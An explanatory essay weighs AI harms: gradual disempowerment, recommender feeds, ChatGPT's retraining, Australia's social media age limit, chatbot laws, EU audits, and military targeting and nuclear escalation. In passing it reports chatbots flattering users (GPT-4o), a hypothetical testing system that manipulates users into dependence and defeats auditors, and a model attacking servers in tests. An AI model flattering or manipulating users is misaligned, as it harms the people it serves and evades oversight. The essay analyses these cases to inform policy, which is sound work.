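Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that the process would go very far if developers could make AI systems reliably do what their owners intend, at little extra cost. People who owned shares or land, or controlled a government, could then stay competitive by delegating to faithful AI agents, which would warn them if their position was weakening. Greenblatt worries more that a small group could use AI to seize power, which needs different remedies. A defender of Kulveit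 and colleagues can answer that good advice doesn't solve a problem of competition, because each company may know that everyone would be better off if all slowed down and still not dare to slow down alone. Most people also own little apart from their ability to work, so they would depend on owners and governments that no longer needed them.

The critics have a good case against extinction as the default outcome, because it would require voters, owners and officials to fail to act for decades while they still could. Their case is weaker against a lasting loss of influence for most people, which would require only that those who still held wealth and power saw little reason to share them. Neither side has much data. Falling employment or rising dependence on chatbots would be consistent with the theory, but also with many milder outcomes.

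In the formula, gradual disempowerment is a tail risk, a small probability of an extremely large loss. Eight billion people can lose at most eight billion QALYs a year, but the loss could continue indefinitely. Even leaving out future generations, a catastrophe that took 40 good years from everyone alive would mean a loss of 320 billion QALYs. If AI products in everyday use added a one in 10,000 chance of that catastrophe, the expected loss would be 32 million QALYs, more than 30 times Vendrov and Nixon's estimate for feeds. If the added chance were one in ten million, the expected loss would be 32,000 QALYs. We can't tell which of these guesses is closer from surveys, trials or hospital records.

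## How far the harms can be reduced

A very large harm can still be a poor target, either because nobody knows how to reduce it or because many capable people are already trying. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on choosing careers that do good, combines these considerations in one calculation. Its article *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health but which many scientists think is very hard to prevent.

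### Good done per extra person

The framework splits the value of one more person's work into three factors:

good done / extra person = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort / extra person)

The three factors are scale, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours calls tractability "solvability" and measures it as the share of the remaining problem that doubling direct effort would solve. Neglectedness is how much one more person adds to the effort, which is 1% if 100 people already work on the problem but only 0.1% if 1,000 do. Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and gives the good done per extra person.

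Problems differ so much in scale, solvability and neglectedness that 80,000 Hours scores each factor logarithmically. A two-point difference represents a factor of ten, and 80,000 Hours adds the scores instead of multiplying them. A problem that causes the loss of a million quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) a year scores 8 for scale. A problem scores 8 for solvability if doubling the effort would solve all of it, and 6 if doubling the effort would solve a tenth. It scores 8 for neglectedness if it has a workforce of 100, and 6 if it has a workforce of 1,000.

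Vendrov and Nixon gave recommender systems 8 for scale, 6 to 7 for solvability and 6 to 8 for neglectedness. An extra person working on the problem saves 1,000,000 × 10% × 0.1% = 100 QALYs a year with the lowest scores and 1,000,000 × 32% × 1% = 3,200 with the highest. The range would be far wider if it included their doubts about the million QALYs.

How tractable the harms look also depends on how broadly someone defines the problem. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to look better than a broad one, as malaria does compared with global health. Flattery by one chatbot will look more tractable than the side effects of AI in general, partly because people pick out narrow problems they already know how to solve.

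### Why companies have not built better feeds already

If better recommender systems would make billions of people better off, it is odd that some of the world's richest companies haven't built them. Vendrov and Nixon considered three explanations: such systems may not be worth much money, they may be too difficult and expensive to develop, or the solution may be a public good, which every competitor could copy once one company had paid for the research.

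Vendrov and Nixon favoured a mixture of the last two, and compared the situation to image recognition before 2012. Google did not invent or fund AlexNet, the neural network that made the modern approach popular, but invested heavily after seeing the result. On this model, companies will adopt better feeds as soon as someone proves them practical and profitable, and outsiders can only make that happen sooner. Their median guess was that 10 to 30 people working for three to five years could bring adoption forward by three years. In the best case a single good paper would save five years, and in the worst case extra researchers would make no difference. They saw about a 30% chance that their model was badly wrong.

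The guess implies a value per person-year at least six times the highest their scores allow. Three years at a million QALYs a year is three million QALYs, and dividing that by 30 to 150 person-years of work gives 20,000 to 100,000 QALYs per person-year. They also wrote that doubling the effort would probably solve much of the problem and perhaps all of it, which would justify a solvability score close to 8.

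They recommended the work mainly because they thought its methods would help make much more capable future AI safe. They gave this benefit a higher total score, 23 to 26, than the benefit to feeds. Rohin Shah replied that anyone with this motive should do whatever helps most with future AI, which probably isn't work on recommender systems.

Events since 2019 have made the first explanation look stronger. Language models can now judge the content of posts, and academics have used one in a browser extension to rerank posts on X, so technical difficulty is less of an excuse. Yet Meta still describes ranking improvements to investors in terms of extra time spent on Reels. A better feed may benefit users a lot without being worth much to a company that sells advertising. In that case, the company would need a reason beyond a successful prototype to adopt it, such as a law or the threat of lawsuits.

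### How neglected the problem is now

In 2019 Vendrov and Nixon estimated that thousands of people worked on recommender systems but fewer than 100 worked full-time on matching them to users' values. They knew of no nonprofit working on the technical problem. More people work on the problem now. OpenAI had part-time help from more than 170 clinicians over a few months of 2025, and the European Commission has well over 100 staff enforcing its rules for online platforms. According to *Why Bans Fail* (2026), dozens of countries and states have adopted, drafted or proposed social media bans for young people. If 1,000 people now work on the problem full-time, its neglectedness score is 6, and an extra person achieves a tenth as much as they would if only 100 did.

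Work on reducing these harms is spread unevenly. Many governments are working on age limits for social media, but a 2026 review of all 40 randomised experiments on restricting social media found that none had included anyone under 16, ScienceBlog reports. The first trial in that age group would address a neglected part of a problem that many people already work on.

The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives too much weight to how neglected a problem is. The reason for counting neglect is that the first people to work on a problem take the best opportunities, so later ones achieve less. But some projects only work above a certain size. A trial that needs 180,000 people in each group to detect a change in suicide attempts is useless with 1,800, and may become possible only after a field has attracted money and political support.

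### What platforms have changed

Platforms have sometimes greatly reduced the viewing of harmful material by changing their ranking. In 2019 YouTube began recommending fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules, such as those promoting miracle cures. By December it reported that Americans were spending 70% less time watching recommended videos of this kind from channels they didn't subscribe to. YouTube itself decided which videos counted. The figure measures only viewing time, so it is unknown whether anyone's beliefs or health improved.

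Facebook's experience suggests that such changes reduce how much people use a product in some cases but not others. From 2017, its formula for ranking posts gave an emoji reaction, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. Internal research found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation. The company cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity did not fall, according to the Washington Post, which saw internal documents. By contrast, when Facebook showed fewer viral videos in late 2017, people spent about 50 million fewer hours a day on the site, a drop of roughly 5%, according to Mark Zuckerberg.

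A change meant to help can also backfire. In 2018 Facebook began to favour posts that started conversations between friends, saying that this was better for people's wellbeing than passive scrolling. Staff later warned in internal memos that the new formula rewarded outrage because outrage gets comments. Vendrov and Nixon worried that a feed which suppresses anger would also suppress justified anger, such as anger at a genocide. In Myanmar, such a feed might have hidden reports of the killings as well as the army's propaganda. They also noted that a company able to suppress anger could use the same ability to amplify it.

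Shah's example was a feed that promotes whatever bridges political divides. Since current affairs nearly always divide people, such a feed might stop recommending news and leave the public ignorant. Researchers can test for this, as in the six-month trial of alternative feeds around the 2024 election, which measured what users knew about the news and found no effect. A company can measure the likely side effects of a change before applying it to everyone, though it can't foresee them all.

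### OpenAI's retraining of ChatGPT

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, had cut undesired responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. Staff had written detailed guides to good and bad answers, checked them with clinicians and trained the model on them. OpenAI also sent some sensitive conversations to safer models, expanded access to crisis lines and added reminders to take breaks.

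| Subject | Fall in undesired responses in real use | Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Acceptable responses in automated tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The first and last columns compare the update with the version of GPT-5 from 15 August, so most of this improvement took little more than two months. The clinicians' figures aren't directly comparable, since they use an older model as the baseline and come from about 1,800 responses in difficult conversations. They support the claim that the model improved, but two clinicians agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. If half of the responses were bad, they would agree 50% of the time by chance.

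OpenAI did not publish what share of responses in real use were undesired before the retraining. If one in ten of the 1.8 million people who may show signs of suicidal planning each week had been getting an undesired response, a 65% cut would still leave 63,000 people getting one. OpenAI counts any response that does not fully meet its own rules as undesired, so the category may mix dangerous encouragement with minor lapses. The largest gap is that nobody has reported whether users fared better. The retraining is good evidence that a developer can quickly change how a chatbot behaves, but weak evidence about how much harm that prevents.

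Some users will object to such changes. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many people complained that they missed its warmth, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. Because users tend to prefer flattery, a company may hesitate to act alone, but a rule covering every company would remove most of the risk of losing users to a competitor. An example published with the update also shows that a chatbot can be warm without confirming a user's belief that aircraft are stealing their thoughts.

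### Australia's age limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required ten large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Parents cannot exempt their children, but neither parents nor children face penalties. Courts can fine platforms up to 49.5 million Australian dollars for systematic failures, and in June 2026 the government announced plans to double that maximum, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

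Social Media Today reports that platforms removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in roughly the first three months. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so the total probably includes many duplicate and abandoned accounts. Surveys of children show the effect better. *Early days, early insights* (2026), the first evaluation by the online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, followed 803 children aged 10 to 15. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% just before the law took effect to 42.1% three months later. The share who used any social media, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%.

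Most children who kept their accounts did so easily. The most common reason, given by 50%, was that the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had estimated their age wrongly. About 37% had listed their age as 16 or over. Few had used a VPN, software that can make a user appear to be in another country. The regulator is investigating five platforms.

Other studies have also found little change. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, surveyed 408 adolescents before the law and three months after it. More than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted platforms. Daily use stayed level among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). If use would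 otherwise have risen in the younger groups too, the law had a small effect that a simple before-and-after comparison would miss. But use may well change differently at different ages.

In July 2026, enforcement of Australia's social media ban for under-16s was still incomplete. In a study of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15, 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026). Their daily use was similar to that of another group surveyed in 2024.

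Stricter age checks might achieve more than these results suggest, because teenagers' choices depend on each other. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) found that Australian teenagers said they would comply only once two-thirds of their peers did. They also saw those who complied as less popular. Two months later, compliance had fallen to about 5%. If the teenagers' answers are accurate, a ban that gets a fifth of them to leave will gradually fail, while one that gets most of them to leave could sustain itself. There are some signs that attitudes are shifting. In the regulator's surveys, the share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85% to 74%.

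The law may have had side effects of its own. Children used messaging services and online games more often than before, and the share using Pinterest, which the regulator had not listed as restricted, rose from 17% to 22%. The share of parents who did not know that their child had used social media in the past four weeks rose from 23% to 33%. There was no comparison group, so some of this might have happened anyway. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) also describes critics who argue that a ban cuts children off from information and each other. Effective checks would require many adults to prove their age too, by showing an identity document or letting software examine their face.

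Nobody knows yet whether the limit improves children's health. The eSafety Commissioner found little change in wellbeing after three months, but had expected little because most children who had accounts still had them. Existing trials are a poor guide even to the effects of a well-enforced limit. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) points out that they mostly measure what happens when people quit after years of use, while the case for an age limit concerns what happens when young teenagers join. A child who turns 13 under an effective ban would not join at that age, and might avoid harms that quitting at 16 would not undo, or might experience them later. Australia plans follow-up surveys for two years, but unless enforcement improves, they cannot show whether an effective limit improves children's health.

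### Laws on companion chatbots

Several American states have begun to regulate companion chatbots. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires companion services to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements and adds protections for minors, including a reminder to take a break at least every three hours and measures against sexually explicit material. Californians harmed by a violation can sue, and from July 2027 companies must report each year how often they refer users to crisis services.

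There is little evidence yet on whether these laws help. The reminders rest on the idea that people give a chatbot too much influence because they forget it is an AI. That is doubtful because, in experiments, flattering advice swayed people no less when they knew it came from an AI. Referrals to crisis services seem more promising, but California's annual reports will count referrals, not the people who got help.

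Companies have sometimes gone further than the law required. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, after several families sued. Such a ban removes both the risk and the comfort some teenagers got from the characters, and a teenager who loses access may move to a service with fewer safeguards.

### Risk assessments and the comparison with drugs

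The laws above target particular products and harms. The European Union's Digital Services Act instead makes the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, look for harms themselves. Every year they must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to elections, fundamental rights, children and users' physical and mental wellbeing. They must consider how their recommender systems contribute, take reasonable measures to reduce the risks, and pay for an independent audit. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The Act was written for platforms and search engines, so its application to chatbots is less certain.

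Companies must also assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on these risks. In April 2024 TikTok introduced an app in France and Spain that rewarded users for watching videos with points they could exchange for vouchers. The Commission opened an investigation because TikTok had not first assessed the risk of addiction. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and in August made a binding commitment not to bring them back in the EU. This is unusually clear evidence that the duty can stop a feature early, although openly rewarding users for watching is easier to object to than a small change in ranking.

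The first audits, published in late 2024, were less revealing. Auditors, many from large accounting firms, grade a company's compliance with each duty. One negative grade makes the overall opinion negative, and many of the largest platforms received at least one. On systemic risks, auditors mostly examined whether the company had followed a sound process, so a good grade does not mean the harm is small. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed the harm from features such as autoplay and endless scrolling.

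Critch and Russell tell a story about how an audit could fail. A company's automated testing system learns to attract users by making them create problems for each other that only the company's tools can solve. Worried employees bring in an outside auditor, but nobody can interpret the testing system well enough to prove anything, and the company carries on. A regulator could avoid some of this difficulty by measuring what happens to users, which does not require understanding the software.

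Critch and Russell argue that algorithms that interact with people will eventually need to be regulated like food and drugs, with companies continually examined for their effects on people and society. They compare the harm to lead in food. The amount in any one meal is too small to notice, but it accumulates and damages mental health, so consumers can't protect themselves by paying attention.

The comparison with drugs works less well for approval before sale. A drug is the same substance years after its trial, while a company may change its feed or chatbot every week. Drug trials usually have a few thousand participants, too few to detect a harm that affects one user in 100,000. And a drug mostly affects the person who takes it, whereas the effect of a social network depends on who else is using it. Pre-release tests can still catch frequent or obvious faults, such as GPT-4o's flattery.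 For rare or slow harms, the better model is how drug regulators monitor the whole population for side effects after approval.

### Monitoring after release

One method is to leave a small random group of users on the old version for months after everyone else switches. Companies already use these held-out groups to study revenue. In 2015 the Google researchers Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang described search-ad experiments that ran long enough to show how users' habits changed. People who saw many poor ads gradually learned to ignore ads in general, so a change that raised revenue at first could lower it later. Partly because of this work, Google halved the number of ads in its mobile search results.

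A company could use the same groups to track users' sleep, loneliness and health. Where people influence each other, it would have to assign each school or town as a whole to one version, which requires a larger study. Withholding an improvement is ethically problematic if the company already has good reason to think the old version is dangerous. When it doesn't know which version is safer, delaying the new one for randomly chosen users is fairer than exposing everyone to it at once.

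Incident reports are cheaper and can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure, which investigators can then study, but they seldom give the rate of a harm. In 1999 American health authorities suspended use of a new rotavirus vaccine after 15 reports of babies with a blocked bowel. Later studies put the risk at about one in 10,000, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine. The reports were informative because the condition is rare in babies and the cases clustered in the days after a dose. A suicide after months of using a chatbot is much harder to interpret, because many suicides occur in any population of a billion and there is no single date of exposure to count from.

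Outsiders need data to check any of this, and companies hold most of it. Companies have good reason to be careful with it, because chat logs and viewing histories are very private, but they also have an interest in withholding embarrassing results. The EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to request data for studying systemic risks, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Researchers can also collect data without a company's help, through browser extensions or by asking users to donate their records. But the volunteers may differ from other users, and these methods can't reproduce a test that a company runs on millions of people.

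### Harms that no single company controls

Even if every company monitored its own systems perfectly and passed its own audit, many companies' systems acting together could still cause harm that no single company could notice or prevent. Critch and Russell therefore want institutions that can observe how the systems interact across the whole economy.

Stock market regulators have taken some steps to reduce such harms. A month after the flash crash of 2010, US regulators began to require a pause in trading when the price of a large company's shares moved by 10% within five minutes. The pause works without anyone having to find out which program is at fault. In 2012 regulators also ordered the exchanges to build a single record of orders across all US markets so that investigators could follow an event from one firm to the next, but the record took eight years to begin operating.

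Harms in markets are easier to reduce because trades pass through a few exchanges, prices are public, and trading can stop for several minutes with little disruption. The influence of chatbots on how people write or whom they confide in can't be paused, and there is no central record of it. A regulator could still require the largest developers to publish comparable figures, and population surveys could look for changes that appear across all of their products. Where the harm comes from competition, as in the gradual loss of human influence, better data would not be enough. Companies and countries would have to accept common limits, which countries have often found difficult in arms control.

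## What military AI does and the harm it causes

Armed forces use AI to find and destroy targets, so much of the harm it does is intended. Military AI also has side effects. Civilians die, governments may go to war more readily when they expect to lose fewer soldiers, and a crisis can escalate before anyone has time to stop it.

### What armed forces use AI for

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Weapons with some of this ability predate the debate about them. Some torpedoes in the Second World War steered towards the sound of a ship (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, 2023). Dozens of countries have long had automatic guns on warships to shoot down incoming missiles. A 2017 survey counted 49 deployed systems that could engage targets without an operator.

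Newer weapons can hunt people and vehicles on land. In 2021 a UN report suggested that a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, had autonomously attacked retreating soldiers in Libya. Such cases are hard to confirm because the same drone can often fly with or without a pilot, and the wreckage may not show which it was doing. In Ukraine, both armies use small drones that keep flying towards a target after jamming has cut off the pilot. These drones are not fully autonomous weapons if the pilot has already picked the target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

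Decision-support systems propose targets or courses of action to a person, who decides. The American system, Maven, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude is built into the Pentagon's targeting platform. In November 2026, Iran accused the United States of using both Maven and Claude against it (*Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War*, International Business Times, 2026). In Gaza, the Israeli army has used the Gospel to propose buildings to bomb and Lavender to rate how likely people are to be militants.

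When human approval becomes a formality, a decision-support system works much like an autonomous weapon. Israeli officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they spent about 20 seconds on each person the AI system Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the target was a man.

AI also helps armies collect and search intelligence. An Associated Press investigation in February 2025 found that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen nearly 200-fold within months of the Hamas attack of October 2023. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit from some of its services after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

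Much military AI is more mundane software that plans transport or predicts when an engine will need repair. According to Maas and colleagues, the Pentagon's research agency claimed that one scheduling tool used in the 1991 Gulf War had paid back 30 years of investment in AI. Such software doesn't kill anyone directly, but it supports whatever operations the army carries out.

Automation is most dangerous in nuclear command, which includes the sensors, communications and people that a state relies on to order a nuclear strike or prevent an unauthorised one. Late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system known as Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". When switched on in a crisis, it could launch the country's missiles semi-automatically, with a few human operators still involved, if it detected a nuclear attack and lost contact with the Kremlin.

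### Deaths and mistaken targets

On 28 February 2026, during American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Stan reports that 120 children were killed, while Jagran's *ईरान-अमेरिका युद्ध* reports more than 150 dead, including 123 children. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that military intelligence had not adequately updated its record of the site after it changed, and that this error passed through an AI-assisted targeting process. Jagran also blames excessive reliance on AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role Claude had played.

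People have made similar mistakes without AI. NATO hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade partly because American databases still listed it at its old address. A planner working by hand from the outdated Minab record might also have approved the strike. AI could still have contributed if it produced more targets than staff had time to check, or if staff trusted a target more because software had proposed it. To tell whether it did, an investigator would need to know who looked at the target, for how long, and what they would have done with a shorter list.

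Faster targeting can cause more mistakes even when it is more accurate:

mistaken strikes = targets attacked × share of targets that are wrong

AI can lower the error rate in targeting and still lead to more mistaken strikes, because it increases the number of targets. Suppose analysts without AI find 10 targets a day and get 10% of them wrong, which leads to one mistaken strike a day. If they find 100 a day with AI and get 4% wrong, there are four. Output can rise far more than this. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas an AI system had produced 100 in a day.

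The sum doesn't establish how many deaths are attributable to AI, because that depends on what would have happened without it. The total may fall if the extra strikes shorten the war or replace shelling that would have killed more people. If the army would otherwise have run out of targets and stopped, nearly all the civilian deaths from the extra strikes are attributable to the software, including those from strikes that hit the right target.

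Lavender is the best-known example of targeting on this scale. According to +972's sources, it marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and a check of a sample found that about 10% had been wrongly marked. If that rate held across the whole list, up to 3,700 people were on it by mistake. This is not a death toll, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and its strikes also killed people who were not on it. The sources said that in the first weeks of the war, officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking militant. Those deaths were a foreseen side effect, since people set the limit and used the software to apply it to thousands of targets.

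The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examined each target independently. Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 deaths by late 2025, but there is no public record of how many came from strikes on targets software proposed.

The role of automation is clearer in some cases of friendly fire. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew had very little time to question the classification. The Americans did not want to shoot down friendly aircraft, so investigators did not have to ask whether the army would have killed the same people by other means. That is usually the hardest question to answer when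 a family is killed in a heavily bombed war zone.

### Whether better targeting spares civilians

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued that machines could eventually treat civilians better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't panic or want revenge, and it can hold its fire when unsure because it has no life to protect. Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, published in 2006, in which about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians.

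Human analysts also make fatal mistakes. In August 2021, American officers in Kabul followed an aid worker's car for hours, decided that he was about to attack the airport, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Software that looked for evidence against their conclusion might have prevented the strike. At Minab, a program that compared recent satellite images with old records might have detected that the site had changed. If such tools work, an army that refuses to use them will kill people it could have avoided killing.

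The argument assumes that commanders will use greater accuracy to protect civilians, but they may use it to attack more targets. According to +972, the Israeli army often dropped unguided bombs on the homes of low-ranking suspects, with the suspects inside, because it did not want to use expensive precision weapons on them. Identifying a suspect more accurately does not protect the neighbours from an unguided bomb.

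Researchers could test the claim by giving two groups of analysts a set of past cases with known outcomes, one group with AI help and one without, and counting how many civilian sites each group approved for attack. Both groups would need realistic deadlines, since an analyst may catch an error in an hour that they would miss in 20 seconds. Armies have the records to run this experiment but also strong reasons to keep the results secret. Until someone publishes such results, it is reasonable to believe that AI can reduce errors per strike, but not that it has reduced civilian deaths overall.

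### A lower political cost of going to war

Leaders who send soldiers abroad have to answer for those who die, which gives them a reason not to fight. Weapons that keep soldiers out of danger weaken that reason. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that it could continue bombing Libya without congressional approval, partly because the operation involved no American ground troops and no serious risk of American casualties. In survey experiments by the political scientists James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke, Americans were more willing to support the use of force when it involved drones.

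Neither example required much AI. Crewed aircraft flew many of the missions over Libya, and people piloted the drones. AI would extend the effect by letting a country fight a long war on the ground with few soldiers of its own. The harm to the other side would not fall, and it may rise if voters at home barely notice the war and so let it go on longer.

Making war less dangerous for soldiers can sometimes do good. Many people think foreign governments should have intervened in Rwanda in 1994, and fear of casualties helped to keep them out. An invaded country also benefits from weapons that protect its soldiers. Since aggressors and defenders can buy the same drones, it is unclear whether drones make war more common overall.

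### Escalation and nuclear weapons

Two automated forces could provoke each other faster than their commanders could follow, much as trading programs did in the flash crash of 2010. A stock exchange can stop trading for a few seconds, but rival armies have no shared authority that could order a pause. In 2020 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that players had not intended. This is weak evidence of what real commanders would do, because it was one game with imaginary weapons.

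The stakes are highest with nuclear weapons. Maas and colleagues distinguish four kinds of escalation. In intentional escalation, a state knowingly escalates because it sees an advantage. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts on false information. In catalytic escalation, a third party sets two nuclear powers against each other. Accidental escalation results from some combination of human and machine failures, without a deliberate and properly informed decision to launch. They describe six ways AI could make one or more of these more likely.

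A state could let software authorise a nuclear launch, or draw up target lists that nobody checks. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Software that acted on the sensors alone would have treated the warning as real. Maas and colleagues found few states interested in automating launch decisions, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of them.

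AI can speed up a conflict until leaders have too little time to check what they are told. Even AI that doesn't work can create this pressure, because a side that believes its enemy's AI can strike within minutes may act early and on poor information.

Nuclear command depends on electricity, intelligence databases, and the vehicles and aircraft that move warheads. An AI failure in any of these could spread to nuclear forces even if the government had kept AI out of the launch system.

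**False information.** Forged videos or messages could mislead leaders about what an enemy is doing, or make it harder for them to agree on the facts and calm a crisis. A third party could also use forgeries to push two of its rivals into fighting.

**Cyberattacks.** AI can help attackers break into nuclear command systems. A country might also attack a satellite that serves conventional forces without realising that the enemy uses it for nuclear warning, and the enemy could mistake this for the start of a nuclear strike. In 2023 Maas and colleagues saw no evidence that states were systematically using AI-enabled cyberweapons. AI has become much better at attacking computers since then, as Claude's attacks on real servers during tests in 2026 showed. AI can also help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do.

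AI could upset the balance between nuclear powers. Nuclear-armed submarines deter attack because they are hard to find, so a country that loses its land-based missiles can still retaliate. If cheap AI-guided underwater drones could track these submarines, a country might feel pressure to use them early for fear of losing them, and its rival might be tempted to strike first. Competition could also lead both sides to adopt AI before it is safe.

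The sixth mechanism is especially hard to prevent because each step can look defensive. A navy may send drones near enemy submarines only to watch them, but the other side can't easily tell this from preparation for an attack. A promise to keep humans in charge of launches would not help, since a human leader could still decide to launch for reasons that seemed sound at the time.

Nobody can put a reliable probability on any of the six. Researchers combine past close calls with expert judgement, but there has never been an all-out nuclear war to check their estimates against. AI could also lower the risk, for instance by recognising false alarms that would confuse a tired officer. But the possible loss is enormous. In some climate models, smoke from 100 nuclear bombs dropped on cities damages harvests around the world and puts as many as two billion people at risk of starvation. Other scientists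 dispute these models.

Agreements and open communication between governments reduce several of these dangers, but both have weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

### Drone swarms as a global catastrophe

Some campaigners describe swarms of small armed drones as weapons of mass destruction. Maas and colleagues take the threat seriously but doubt that swarms could soon cause a global catastrophe, which they define as at least a million deaths across several regions of the world within a few years.

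Cost is one reason drone swarms offer little advantage as a means of mass killing to states that already have nuclear weapons. The physicist Anthony Aguirre estimated that a drone able to kill one person might cost as little as $100. If half of them fail, killing 100,000 people takes 200,000 drones, or $20 million, and doubling that to pay for delivery gives $40 million. An American B61 nuclear bomb costs about $4.9 million, excluding the aircraft that carries it, and estimates for a North Korean warhead run from $18 million to $53 million. Swarms could still appeal to a state or group that can't obtain fissile material.

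Maas and colleagues also doubted that factories could make enough attack drones, citing a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 of them over the following decade. The war in Ukraine has made that forecast obsolete. Ukraine's defence ministry alone planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, so the number of drones no longer looks like the main obstacle.

The other obstacles remain. Most of Ukraine's drones fly a few tens of kilometres at most, usually need a pilot for much of the flight, and often miss. An attacker who wanted to kill a million people across several continents would have to move enormous numbers of them close to cities without being caught, then overcome whatever defences the survivors improvised. Terrorists would find this harder still. But Maas and colleagues allow for worse cases, such as drones that spread a biological agent or a government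 that uses them for genocide against its own population. Such a government already controls the territory, so distance and secrecy would matter much less.

### Talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

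In October 2026, Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol on AI weapons (Løvold (2026), *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A Peruvian diplomat due to chair one of the conference's committees then suggested giving the talks until 2028. Later that month, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

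The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons (Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026)). Instead, a group of government experts will draft an "instrument" during 2027 and 2028, and members will then decide whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

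Supporters of a treaty could leave the convention and negotiate among themselves, as others did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, according to Jurist. The mine ban greatly reduced the use of and trade in mines, even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. However, in 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack.

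A treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than the mine ban. Inspectors can count mines, but a software update could quickly turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one. A ban would also not cover decision-support systems, in which a person gives the final approval. If the reports are right, AI contributed to mistaken strikes in Gaza and at Minab mainly through these systems.

The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. One reason is that member states remain responsible for their own national security. A system built exclusively for an army is exempt even if it uses the same model as a general-purpose chatbot that the Act covers. If someone uses a military system for a civilian purpose, the Act applies to that use.

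### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

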